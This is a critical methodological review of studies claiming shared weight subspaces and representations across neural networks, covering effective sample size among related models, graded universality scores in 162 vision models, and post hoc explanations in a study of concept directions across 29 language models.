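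Even then, the parent model can still affect the performance test, because a reconstructed model is the mean plus its projection onto the shared directions. The mean of 500 descendants is close to the parent, which is already a capable network, and each reconstructed vision transformer keeps its own final layer. The 87.8% figure therefore needs a comparison with the mean alone, without the shared directions. Kaushik and colleagues ran a different control on the Mistral adapters. They projected the adapters onto the leftover directions, and performance was far worse. This is good evidence that the leading directions matter for adapters of Mistral-7B, but adapters of another pretrained model might have quite different ones.

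The adapters may share their starting values as well as their base model. In standard LoRA training, *A* starts from random numbers and *B* from zero. Each Mistral adapter has rank 16, so its *A* has 16 rows. If all 500 adapters started from the same seed and *A* moved little during training, the stacked rows would lie close to 16 directions for that reason alone. Repeating the analysis on adapters trained from different seeds would test this. The revised paper acknowledges a related problem, that many pairs of matrices give the same product. For any invertible matrix *R*, the pair *BR* and *R*<sup>−1</sup>*A* changes the model exactly as *B* and *A* do. The paper's adapter analysis therefore describes the stored matrices rather than the change they make to the model. Analyzing the product *BA* would avoid this problem.

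On their project page, Kaushik and colleagues say their results suggest that architecture shapes weight geometry more than data does. The fine-tuned collections can't show this, because models in them that share an architecture were also fine-tuned from the same parent model.

The result also may not extend to independently trained transformers, because the method does not match neurons across models. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges a network's weights without changing its output. Descendants inherit their parent's neuron order, but nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one. Even when Gurnee and colleagues searched for matching neurons across retrained copies of one model, they found clear counterparts for only 1 to 5% of them.

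### Networks trained from scratch

The objection does not apply to one experiment in the original version, in which Kaushik and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 image classifiers from random starting weights on five different datasets. Projecting the classifiers onto the shared subspace lowered their average accuracy from 90.9% to 87.6%. The largest drop, from 93.5% to 83.8%, was on photographs of pets.

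The revision expands this to nine networks, whose training data include faces, digits and medical scans. For five of them, it compares a subspace built from all nine networks with one built from the other eight. The table gives average accuracy after projection. The original networks averaged 81.0%.

| Variance kept | Network included | Network left out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| 70% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
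| 80% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

This is the paper's best evidence about independent networks, since leaving a network out makes very little difference at the higher thresholds. ImageNet-1K is largely a subset of ImageNet-21K, but the datasets are otherwise quite different from each other.

The experiment supports a much smaller claim, though. Each row of the table is a single filter, the small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so the shared subspace lies in a space of only nine dimensions. A 1×1 filter has one weight, so one direction always describes it perfectly. In the standard ResNet-50, 36 of the 52 layers in this analysis have 1×1 filters, and projecting them as the paper describes would leave them unchanged.

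The 3×3 filters do share real structure. ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3×3 filters, and the paper counts 1.28 million coefficients at the 60% threshold and 2.10 million at 80%, which implies an average of one or two directions per filter. Filters of random numbers would need six directions at 60% and eight at 80%. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so smooth filters are useful for almost any image task. A fixed set of smooth patterns might therefore do as well as the learned subspace, but the experiment does not test this. Each network also has its own coefficients for every filter, so networks can share these directions and still have learned very different things.

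Filters avoid the problem of neuron order because the top left corner of a filter means the same thing in every network. Success with filters is therefore weak evidence about transformers, whose weight matrices have no such fixed layout.

The revision adds two collections of 20 models each. The first consists of StyleGAN2 image generators, most apparently trained from scratch, and the analysis again uses filters as rows. When the subspace was computed without the generator being tested, the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, changed by an average of −0.004 across 18 generators. That average is small because much larger gains and losses cancelled out; the changes had a standard deviation of 0.26. The reconstructed images matched the originals with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 decibels, equivalent to a typical pixel error of 10% of the full range.

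The other collection is closer to the transformer case because its weight matrices come from networks trained from scratch, each to generate a different 3D shape. Projecting the weights onto a subspace that held 95% of their variance raised the average distance between the generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087. However, each network had helped define that subspace, and any set of weights can pass this kind of test if the subspace has enough directions. The informative results would be how many directions were needed and how well they fit a network that wasn't used to find them.

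None of these experiments includes transformers trained from scratch. Earlier studies compared copies of GPT-2 and Pythia trained from different seeds. Those copies are public, so a first test would require no new training.

### A score that rewards relatedness

Kaushik and colleagues explain the weaker results for ResNet-50 by saying that nine models are too few to estimate the subspace well. To judge whether a collection is adequate, the revision introduces a suitability score. For each layer, the score is a product of three factors, one of which is

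1 − e<sup>−*N*/20</sup>,

where *N* is the number of models. This factor is 0.36 for nine independent networks and almost exactly 1 for 500 descendants of one parent. If those descendants counted as a single model, it would be 0.05. Another factor is higher when a certain statistic of the weights varies less between models, which is also what one would expect of close relatives. The score can thus favour a collection for being related.

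The score also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The paper proposes that each architecture has an ideal universal subspace, which can be approximated more closely with better models and larger collections, but it leaves testing this to future work. A poor reconstruction can then be blamed on an unsuitable collection, even though a good one counts as support for the hypothesis. The revision describes its ResNet-50 results as more like a lower bound on what a better subspace would achieve. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to say in advance how many independent models are enough and how poor a reconstruction would count against it.

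### What the theory shows in each version

The original theory treats each trained network as a function. It assumes that tasks are independent draws from a fixed population of tasks, and that there is a subspace that best captures the true functions for that population. The main theorem bounds the error in estimating the operator *S* that defines this subspace:

error ≤ *c*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sup>2</sup>√(log(*c*<sub>2</sub>/δ)/*T*) + (2*B*η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub>).

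Here *T* is the number of tasks, *B* limits the size of the functions, η<sub>1</sub> and η<sub>2</sub> are the average error and average squared error in learning each task, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are constants. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. As the number of tasks grows and the learning errors shrink, the estimate approaches the true subspace if a clear gap separates the leading directions from the rest.

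The theorem is about estimating a population's best *k*-dimensional subspace, and it applies even if that subspace captures very little of the variation. It also concerns functions, and networks with the same function can have different weights.

The revision is more careful than the original, stating that the theory does not prove universality and that the standard bounds behind the original's assumption about learning error do not guarantee that a learned function is close to the true one. It adds a link between functions and weights, but only for a simplified linear model of training in which every network starts from the same weights. This setup describes fine-tuning better than training from scratch.

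A further theorem does cover independently trained networks, giving conditions under which two networks trained on separate samples from the same distribution would have nearby weight subspaces in every layer. One condition is that training picks out the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, and the revision calls proving this for general networks an open problem. Another is that if two networks have nearby subspaces in one layer, the inputs to their next layer vary in similar ways. Two networks that differ only in the order of their first-layer neurons break this condition, because their first-layer subspaces are the same but their second-layer inputs are in a different order. The theorem therefore assumes away the main difficulty in comparing separately trained networks.

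The revision also qualifies an experiment that merged eight vision models into one. The original reported that the merged model kept 83.5% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the best of six other methods. The revision explains that the paper's method keeps separate coefficients for each task, whereas the other methods produce a single set of weights, and it presents the experiment as an illustration. It still calls the evidence for universal subspaces conclusive.

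### Effective sample size

The cost of relatedness can be calculated. Suppose a researcher scores *n* models for some property, and the scores have variance σ<sup>2</sup>. The models form families of size *m*, such as descendants of the same parent. Scores within a family have correlation *r*, and scores from different families are uncorrelated. The variance of the average score is

(1/*n*<sup>2</sup>)[*n*σ<sup>2</sup> + *n*(*m* − 1)*r*σ<sup>2</sup>] = (σ<sup>2</sup>/*n*)[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

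The first term in the brackets on the left is the variance of the models themselves, and the second comes from the *m* − 1 relatives of each model. For independent models, the variance would be σ<sup>2</sup> divided by their number. The number of independent models that would give the same precision, the effective sample size, is therefore

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

For 29 models in eight equal families, *m* is 3.625. If *r* is 0.5, the effective sample size is 29/2.3125, or about 12.5. If 500 models descend from one parent and *r* is 1, the effective sample size is 1.

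| Correlation *r* | 500 models, 1 family | 500 models, 50 families | 29 models, 8 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 263 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 91 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 8 |

Adding more descendants of the same parent helps very little, because the effective size of a single family cannot exceed 1/*r*. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a million fine-tuned versions of one model would count as no more than ten independent models.

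Relatedness among models can greatly reduce the lower limit on prevalence. If all 500 models had a property and were independent, the limit would be 99.4%, but with an effective sample size of 1 it is 5%. For the 29 models with *r* = 0.5, the limit falls from 90% to about 79%. These adjusted limits are approximate because the formula is for the precision of an average.

The problem is worse when families differ in size. Suppose 120 of 200 models were identical and the other 80 were independent of them and of each other. The 120 would account for 60% of any simple average, and the effective sample size would be only 2.8. Giving each family equal weight, with the 120 as one family and each of the other 80 as its own, would raise it to 81. Linguists face the same problem when they count related languages.

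The correlation *r* has to be estimated from the data, as the share of the total variance that lies between families. This share can't be measured in a collection with only one family, so we can't use the data to estimate how little we can infer from its 500 models about others. Estimating *r* requires several unrelated parents, which would also let researchers leave out whole families when testing a prediction.

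The effective sample size also depends on the population. Kaushik and colleagues built subspaces from increasing numbers of Mistral adapters and used them to reconstruct adapters for nine other tasks. They scored the reconstructed adapters by how closely their outputs matched reference answers.

| Adapters used to build the subspace | Score on nine other tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
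| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, no projection | 73.7 |

If the adapters had been interchangeable, 50 would have done as well as 450. They are a large and useful sample for a claim about how Mistral-7B changes when fine-tuned on tasks of this kind. But they all come from one network, so they count as only one example for a claim about networks with Mistral-7B's architecture.

### How similar are models with the same parent?

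An earlier paper, *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), made a narrower claim from an even larger collection. It found a weight subspace in over 60,000 versions of one image generator, each fine-tuned to depict a different person. Sampling new weights from this subspace produced models that depict new people, and some directions in it corresponded to changes such as adding a beard. The paper presents the result as a finding about customised versions of a base model, and 60,000 versions of one model are an appropriate sample for that claim.

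Descendants of one parent also form subgroups. *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on the same dataset form a tight cluster in weight space, while those fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task form a looser one. A single value of *r* can't describe both levels of grouping. For the GPT-2 collection, it would matter whether two models share a parent and, if so, whether they also share an uploader's recipe.

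The training method also affects how a model's weights change. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six objectives. Three of them (imitating worked answers, imitating only a filtered set, and weighting the answers by reward) changed the weights in nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed them in a perpendicular direction. The model trained this way also solved 93.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87% to 88% for the others.

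These cosines show that fine-tuning can change the weights of models with the same parent in different ways. They are not values of *r*, which depends on the property being scored. Even when the models' fine-tuning changes are unrelated, a property inherited from the parent could have an *r* close to 1, so a correlation estimated for one property may be badly wrong for another.

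## Shared dimensions in 162 vision models: recurrence measured by degree

Most of the models in the weight-subspace study were derived from a few parent models. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models that vary much more in architecture, training objective and training data. They also measured the degree to which a model has a property, rather than only whether it has it. For each component of a model's representation, they measured how closely it recurs in each of the other 161 models and averaged the results.

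### From similar images to matched dimensions

Every model processed the same 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a collection with 12 pictures of each of 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers took the activations from the layer just before the output and computed the similarity of every pair of images. If *z*<sub>*i*</sub> and *z*<sub>*j*</sub> are the activations for two images, their similarity is

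*S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(−‖*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *z*<sub>*j*</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> / 2σ<sup>2</sup>).

This is 1 for images with identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ.

They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Dimension *k* gives every image *i* a loading *W*<sub>*ik*</sub>, which is zero or positive, so that

*S*<sub>*ij*</sub> ≈ *W*<sub>*i*1</sub>*W*<sub>*j*1</sub> + … + *W*<sub>*i*50</sub>*W*<sub>*j*50</sub>.

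Two images are similar if they have high loadings on the same dimensions. One dimension, for example, has its highest loadings on close-up photographs of food, and another on round, dial-like objects. Ruling out negative loadings makes the dimensions easier to interpret, because they can add similarity but never cancel it. It also helps fix the axes, because if loadings could be negative, any rotation of the 50 dimensions would reproduce the table equally well, leaving no particular dimension to look for in another model.

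To compare two models, the researchers treated each dimension as a list of 22,248 loadings and scored each pair of dimensions by the squared cosine between their lists. They matched the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of the other to maximize the total score. If each dimension could take its best match instead, 43% of the candidates would never be chosen and others would be chosen repeatedly. The one-to-one requirement made little difference to the scores here, since those from the two methods had a correlation of 0.978.

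They then corrected for chance much as Gröger and colleagues did, by shuffling the images in one model 1,000 times and repeating the matching each time. They set any score at or below the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescaled the rest so that a perfect score stayed at 1. A dimension's universality is its average adjusted score over the other 161 models, and a model's universality is the average universality of its 50 dimensions.

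The average for the 162 models is 0.196. The decomposition gives slightly different dimensions each time it runs, so the highest attainable value is slightly below 1. When Mahner and colleagues ran it five times on the same model and matched the results, the median score was 0.84. Agreement between different models is therefore less than a quarter of the agreement between repeated analyses of one model. Mahner and colleagues consider 0.84 a generous upper limit because retrained copies of a model would probably agree less. They did not test retrained copies, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from differences in design and how much would appear between copies of one model trained from different seeds.

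### What a pass count discards

Suppose four dimensions from one model have the following scores in five other models, before any correction for chance. The numbers are invented.

| Dimension | Scores in five models | Passes at 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.45, 0.45 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | 3 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
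| D | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.45 |

A and B have the same pass count, although A has near-perfect matches in three models and B barely passes. C ranks last by this count, even though it resembles something in every model and has a higher average than B. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would raise C's count from zero to five. The count of universal neurons in GPT-2 was also sensitive to the cut-off.

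But averaging loses information too. C and D have the same average, although C has a moderate match in every model and D has a good match in three models and none in the other two. A universality of 0.2 could mean a perfect match in one model out of five or a weak match in all of them, so it can't be read as the fraction of models that share the dimension. Reporting the distribution of each dimension's 161 scores would distinguish these cases.

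A graded score also needs a null baseline, because a score of zero may not correspond to chance. Like attention weights, loadings are never negative, so even unrelated dimensions can have quite a high cosine. If chance alone produced scores of 0.4 in the example, the adjusted averages would be 0.58 for A, 0.35 for D, 0.15 for B and 0.08 for C. Dimension C, which had tied for second, would be last because all five of its matches were barely better than chance.

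Mahner and colleagues checked their own baseline by scoring representations that should have little in common with a trained model.

| Representation scored | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

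Noise scores slightly above zero because about 5% of chance matches exceed the 95th percentile and the rest count as zero. In the last row, untrained networks of 79 designs had more in common with each other than the trained models did, so a score well above the shuffled baseline doesn't show that training produced the shared dimensions. The 0.047 is better evidence that it did, because it means that the dimensions untrained networks share are mostly different from those trained models share.

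### What the shared dimensions represent

The most universal dimensions mostly distinguish between object categories. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between categories, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between pictures in the same category. A dimension with random loadings would have about 8% of its variation between categories.

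Human judgements fit this pattern. The researchers showed people the 64 images with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the images shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither. More universal dimensions were more often judged interpretable (rank correlation 0.55) and conceptual (0.61). The labels were unreliable, since two random halves of the raters agreed on the majority label only 57% of the time, but a test without raters gave a similar result. Universality correlated at 0.62 with how well a language model's representations of the category names predicted a dimension's loadings. Its correlation with how well simple image statistics predicted them was zero.

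Two further results limit what can be concluded from this. First, removing a universal dimension worsened the approximation of a model's similarities little more than removing a model-specific one (correlation 0.08), so the model-specific dimensions are not just minor variation around a shared core. Second, conceptual content depends on the layer. In early layers, where average universality was almost twice as high (0.377), raters labelled only 3% of dimensions as purely conceptual, and universality did not correlate with that label.

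Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (correlation 0.76) and the activity of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects (0.74). For untrained networks, scored against each other, the correlation was 0.67 for human choices but only 0.06 for macaque neurons. Some of the link with human choices may come from the images and architectures, but the link with macaque neurons seems to require training.

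### Architecture, objective, data and performance

Mahner and colleagues conclude that architecture, objective or training data alone does not account for universality. They specified five comparisons in advance, each varying one of these factors while keeping the others roughly constant, and applied a Bonferroni correction.

| What varied | Models tested | Size of effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
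| Architecture | 64 | 7% of variance | 0.33 |
| Visual task | 23 | 60% of variance | below 0.001 |
| Self-supervised objective | 10 | 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
| Training with captions | 9 | 38% of variance | 0.43 |
| Larger version of ImageNet | 12 | 0.18 standard deviations | above 0.99 |

Only the visual task had a significant effect. The networks used to compare tasks came from Taskonomy, a project that trained one architecture on the same images for many tasks. Object and scene classification produced the largest number of universal dimensions, while tasks such as removing noise from an image produced the fewest.

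The other rows are weak evidence that the design choices do not matter. With only nine or ten models, even a large effect can fail to reach significance. The Bonferroni correction makes this worse because it reduces false positives by raising the risk of missing a real effect, which is the more relevant error when the conclusion is that there is no effect. Without the correction, the difference for the self-supervised objective, which is very large by the usual standards, would have a p-value of 0.013. Even for architecture, the largest comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from no effect to 29% of the variance. To support a claim of no effect, the researchers would need to say how large a difference would matter and show that the interval excludes it.

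Seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different training data had more similar universality than seven models drawn at random from the 162 (p = 0.009). This comparison was meant to show that the choice of training data matters little, but it suggests that architecture, objective or size does matter. The random models also differed in these factors. If none of them affected universality, holding them fixed should not have made the CLIP models more alike.

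In a later experiment, further training to match human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models, from an average of 0.203 to 0.258. This is the most direct evidence that a model's training affects how much it shares with other models.

Among the 101 models with a reported ImageNet accuracy, universality had a rank correlation of −0.04 with accuracy, and it had no significant correlation with model size either. This seems to conflict with Huh and colleagues, who found that vision models that solved more tasks were more similar. But they compared capable models with each other, while the universality score compares each model with all the others, including weak ones. A group of capable models could converge without becoming more similar to the rest.

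### What the stability checks rule out

A universality score depends on which other models are in the set. Mahner and colleagues tested how much in two ways. First, they drew 32 models at random, about 20% of the set, recomputed the universality scores within that subset, and compared the ranking of its models with their ranking in the full set. Over 1,000 draws, the median rank correlation was 0.97, and 95% of the draws fell between 0.84 and 0.99. Second, they recomputed each model's universality using only models from other architecture classes, so that a transformer's score, for example, no longer included its similarity to other transformers. These scores correlated at 0.83 with the originals.

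The first check makes it unlikely that a handful of unusual models determine the ranking, or that 162 models are too few to establish it. The correlation is slightly inflated because comparisons within a subset also count toward the full scores. More importantly, the check cannot detect a problem with the mix of models, because a random subset has roughly the same mix as the full set. It would not detect, for example, if most of the models were close relatives.

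Excluding related architectures addresses part of that problem, and 0.83 is high enough to rule out that models rank highly only because the set contains many of their own kind. But even convolutional networks, the largest class, were still compared with about 60 models, almost twice as many as in the random subsets, so the smaller number of models doesn't explain the drop from 0.97. Architecture must have some influence on the ranking, and as in the weight-subspace study, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of models.

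Both checks concern the ranking of the models, which can stay the same even if every score falls. They would not show, for instance, that resemblance within architecture classes had doubled the average universality. The ranking could also stay the same while different individual dimensions counted as universal, because each model's score is an average over 50 dimensions.

Neither check can separate a general property of vision from the effect of common training data. At least 87 of the 162 models learned from ImageNet or its larger version, and 64 of them learned to sort images into the same 1,000 classes. Such models could easily share dimensions that distinguish kinds of object. A transformer and a convolutional network trained on ImageNet belong to different architecture classes, so the second check does not remove any of their resemblance. A better test would leave out every model that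 shares training data with the one being scored. The researchers repeated the analysis on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in cluttered scenes, and found a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings, but the models had still learned from the same images as before.

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, give a graded score to each image instead of each dimension. They rotate all the models' activations to fit a common average, then measure how similarly the models represent each image. The scores were highly correlated between groups of vision models that differed in architecture, size or objective. For example, an image represented similarly across convolutional networks tends to be represented similarly across transformers. Scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones.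 Scores were high for typical examples of a category and low for cluttered or ambiguous pictures.

### Dimensions shared with other networks and the brain

An earlier study, *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024), used a more lenient definition of recurrence. It used regression to predict each principal component of one network's activations from all the sampled activations of another network. A component's universality was the median correlation between its predicted and actual values across the other networks. A component can therefore have high universality even if no single dimension in another network resembles it, as long as some combination of neurons reproduces it. Because the study tested predictions on images not used to fit the regression, an unrelated network would score about zero, so the measure needs less correction for chance.

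Chen and Bonner varied one thing at a time across four sets of networks: 20 copies of one design trained from different seeds, 19 architectures, 9 training tasks, and 20 untrained copies with different random weights. In the three trained sets, most of the more than 200,000 dimensions had universality near zero, but a small number were shared by nearly all the networks. Brain scans of eight people looking at the same images also predicted these shared dimensions unusually well. Reducing each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions hardly lowered its similarity to the brain.

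The untrained networks make this result much easier to interpret. They also shared dimensions, as expected when similar filters process the same images, but these dimensions mostly reflected simple features such as gradual changes in brightness and were much less similar to brain activity. Universality alone would not have distinguished them from learned dimensions.

Chen and Bonner acknowledged that their trained networks had "a shared visual diet". In a preliminary test, they compared four networks of one design trained on different image sets, including faces and places, and still found some strongly shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues scored four networks from the same family against their 162 models. Universality was lowest for the network trained on faces (0.056) and highest for the one trained on ImageNet (0.106), which suggests that broader training data makes a model more typical.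 But even the ImageNet network was far below the average of 0.196, so much of its shortfall must come from something other than its training images, such as its older architecture or its training objective.

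## Concept directions in 29 language models: exceptions explained after the fact

Mahner and colleagues gave every vision model a graded score, so no model counted as an exception. Studies that count how many models pass a test do produce exceptions, and researchers often explain them by pointing to something unusual about the model that failed. An explanation devised after seeing the failure is post hoc. It may be correct, but language models differ in so many ways that researchers can nearly always find a difference that plausibly explains the failure.

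The first version of Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps*, from May 2026, reported a pattern across 23 language models and explained several exceptions to it after the fact. For the second version, from August, Henry expanded the collection to 29 models, repeated the measurements and listed the claims that no longer held, including nearly all of those explanations.

### Where a concept's direction settles

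A concept direction separates a model's activations on texts that express a concept from its activations on texts that don't. Henry used 17 concepts, such as negation, deception and urgency, with about 250 pairs of passages for each. The passages in a pair share a topic, but only one expresses the concept. If *h̄*<sub>+</sub> and *h̄*<sub>−</sub> are the average activations of the two groups at some layer, the concept direction there is

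*u* = (*h̄*<sub>+</sub> − *h̄*<sub>−</sub>) / ‖*h̄*<sub>+</sub> − *h̄*<sub>−</sub>‖.

The separation at that layer is the distance between the two averages, divided by the typical spread within the groups.

Many researchers take the direction from the layer where separation peaks. Henry objects that the direction is still rotating there. The method divides a model's layers into regions, each usually containing one peak in separation. The cosine between the direction at a region's first layer and the direction at its last layer averages 0.285, a turn of about 73 degrees. The direction should have settled by the first layer after the region, called the handoff layer.

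To compare the two choices, Henry removed each direction from the model's activations, replacing *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,

and measured how much separation remained at the final layer. The direction that left less separation won the trial. With 17 concepts in 29 models there were 493 trials, and the handoff layer won 341 of them (69%). It won most of the concepts in 21 of the 29 models. Even if the models were independent random draws, the lower limit on the share of models like this would be 56%, so the result is a tendency with many exceptions.

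### Counting models instead of trials

The May version reported a p-value of 3.21 × 10<sup>−17</sup> for the advantage of the handoff layer, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size to check whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. It treated the trials as independent, although 17 of them came from each model.

The trials were clearly not independent. The handoff layer won 66% of them in May, so if they were independent, it would have about one chance in 1,100 of winning all 17 trials in a given model. It won all 17 in four of the 23 models, but only four of 17 in Qwen2.5-14B. Henry acknowledged the dependence in May and reported a second test that used one number per model, the share of concepts for which the handoff layer won. That test gave a p-value of 0.010. In August Henry dropped the trial-level test as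 pseudoreplication and kept the model-level one, which gave a p-value of 0.0013 for 29 models.

The cost of the correlation can be estimated from a later comparison on the same 493 trials, for which Henry published every model's count. Trials within a model had a correlation of about 0.35, which gives an effective sample size of

493 / (1 + 16 × 0.35) ≈ 75.

The model-level test has a milder form of the same problem. The 29 models come from eight families. Eight of the models are from Pythia, five are from OPT (Meta's older open models) and five are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If scores within a family were correlated at 0.5, the 29 models would carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

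Henry also retested the claim each time the collection grew. The p-value was 0.15 with 16 models, but a p-value of 0.0013 would still be significant after correcting for three attempts. The average advantage over the peak layer is therefore reasonably well supported for these families, but the explanations of where it fails are much weaker.

### The attention-type split

In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own keys and values, the numbers that determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values to save memory. In May the handoff layer won most concepts in 11 of 13 models with multi-head attention but in only 2 of 7 with grouped-query attention, a split Henry called pronounced. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.022, because only 1,730 of the 77,520 ways to distribute 13 successes among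 20 models favour multi-head attention at least this strongly.

The five grouped-query models that failed were all from Qwen2.5. The other two grouped-query models, a Llama and a Mistral, both favoured the handoff layer. Membership of the Qwen2.5 family therefore fitted the failures better than grouped-query attention did. The test also treated the five failures as independent, although the models share a developer and a training recipe.

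By August the split had disappeared:

| Data | Multi-head | Grouped-query | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May results | 11 of 13 | 2 of 7 | 0.022 |
| May results plus six new models | 14 of 17 | 4 of 9 | 0.063 |
| August, with the original models measured again | 13 of 17 | 6 of 9 | 0.462 |

Adding the new models was enough to make the result no longer significant. Most of the remaining change came from three of the original models, which switched sides when Henry measured them again. One, Pythia-160M, went from winning 59% of its concepts to 29%. Henry had also corrected some labels for one concept, but this did not affect the count of grouped-query models. The cause of the switches is unknown because the new run overwrote the old data.

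The August result is fragile too. In two Qwen models, the handoff layer leads by 9 concepts to 8, and if it lost one more concept in each, the p-value would be 0.12. The data no longer support an effect of attention type, but they can't rule one out.

The original p-value would have been unconvincing even without new data, because attention type was only one of the ways to divide the models. The table of models in the May version also lists their family, parameter count, number of layers and width. If these were five available splits, and Henry would have reported whichever one separated successes from failures, the chance that at least one would reach 0.022 by luck is

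1 − (1 − 0.022)<sup>5</sup> = 10.5%

for independent splits. A Bonferroni correction gives 5 × 0.022 = 0.11, which is somewhat too strict because the splits overlap. But a researcher who has already seen which models failed can also discard unpromising splits without computing a p-value for them, which makes the real number of comparisons hard to know.

Another contrast between attention types was based on only three models. When Henry removed a concept's directions at several layers at once, the effect was weaker than that of the best single-layer removal in two multi-head models and stronger in one grouped-query model. Earlier results had led Henry to expect weaker links between layers in grouped-query models, but this one had stronger links. In the May version, Henry tried to reconcile the two findings by suggesting that shared keys and values leave fewer alternative routes for information.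 In August Henry withdrew this explanation, noting that it was untested and "constructed after seeing the sign".

### Explaining an exception to an artefact

The handoff layer is never earlier than the peak, so it might do better merely because it is deeper. In May, Henry addressed this by comparing the handoff layer with another layer of similar relative depth, chosen without regard to whether the direction had settled. The handoff layer did better in 88% of these trials and removed an average of 32.5 percentage points more separation.

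The comparison had two exceptions, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Henry attributed both to sliding-window attention, in which a layer can look back only a fixed number of tokens. But Mistral-7B-v0.3 does not use sliding-window attention; its developer had dropped it one version earlier. The explanation was also doubtful for Gemma-2-2b. The larger Gemma-2-9b uses sliding-window attention in the same alternating layers, yet it was not an exception in May. Henry also cut passages off at 512 tokens, far fewer than the 4,096 in Gemma 2's window, so the window could not have restricted attention on any of them. Henry could have checked all of this in May without running another experiment.

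The August version reports Mistral as an unexplained exception, but by then the pattern it departed from had turned out to be an artefact of the May comparison. That comparison had removed directions at several handoff layers, 2.57 on average, but at only one control layer. The control layer was also much shallower than most of the handoff layers, because Henry had matched its depth to the first of them. When Henry gave each handoff layer its own control at a similar depth, the handoff layers won only 263 of 493 trials (53%), and the model-level p-value was 0.456.

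The handoff layer's advantage over the peak is therefore probably an effect of depth. Henry accepted this and withdrew the claim that the settling point is a special place to intervene. A comparison with randomly chosen layers in 13 models was more favourable to the handoff layer, which won 76% of trials overall but failed in three models. Two of the three were Qwen models, and this time Henry offered no explanation.

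### One significant result out of eight

Henry then checked whether a small advantage remained in the corrected comparison after excluding models with known measurement problems. The answer depended on which models Henry excluded and which statistic summarised each model. Henry tried four lists of models and two statistics: the share of concepts won and the median difference in separation removed.

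| Models included | Trials won | p-value, share won | p-value, median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 53% | 0.456 | 0.804 |
| 25, without two GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models | 61% | 0.037 | 0.104 |
| 25, following a companion study | 56% | 0.242 | 0.563 |
| 23, leaving out models excluded from either list of 25 | 60% | 0.055 | 0.162 |

Only one of the eight combinations gave a p-value below 0.05 (0.037), and it used the paper's own list and summary statistic. A researcher who had run only that analysis could have reported a significant result in good faith. Multiplying 0.037 by eight to correct for the number of tests gives 0.30, but this correction is too strict because the tests share most of their data. Henry declined to claim the effect. Comparing the eight combinations is a small version of the planned sweeps that researchers use to check how much a result depends on analysis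 choices.

The excluded models are a more serious concern than the number of tests. The two GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models had the four lowest scores in the collection and won only 3 of their 68 trials. Dropping the four lowest scorers would raise the average of any collection, so the reasons for dropping them must not depend on their scores.

The reason for excluding the Gemma models meets this requirement. Henry split the pairs of passages in half and estimated each concept direction twice. In Gemma-2-2b the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models, so 250 pairs are too few to locate its directions reliably. A companion study found that agreement with *n* pairs roughly follows 1/(1 + *c*/*n*), with *c* about 49 for Gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2. By this formula, a cosine of 0.95 requires 19*c* pairs, or about 930 for Gemma-2-2b and 63 for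 GPT-2. This explanation also came after the results, but it predicts what more data should show. A larger pool of pairs exists, but Henry has not yet used it to rerun the comparison on the Gemma models.

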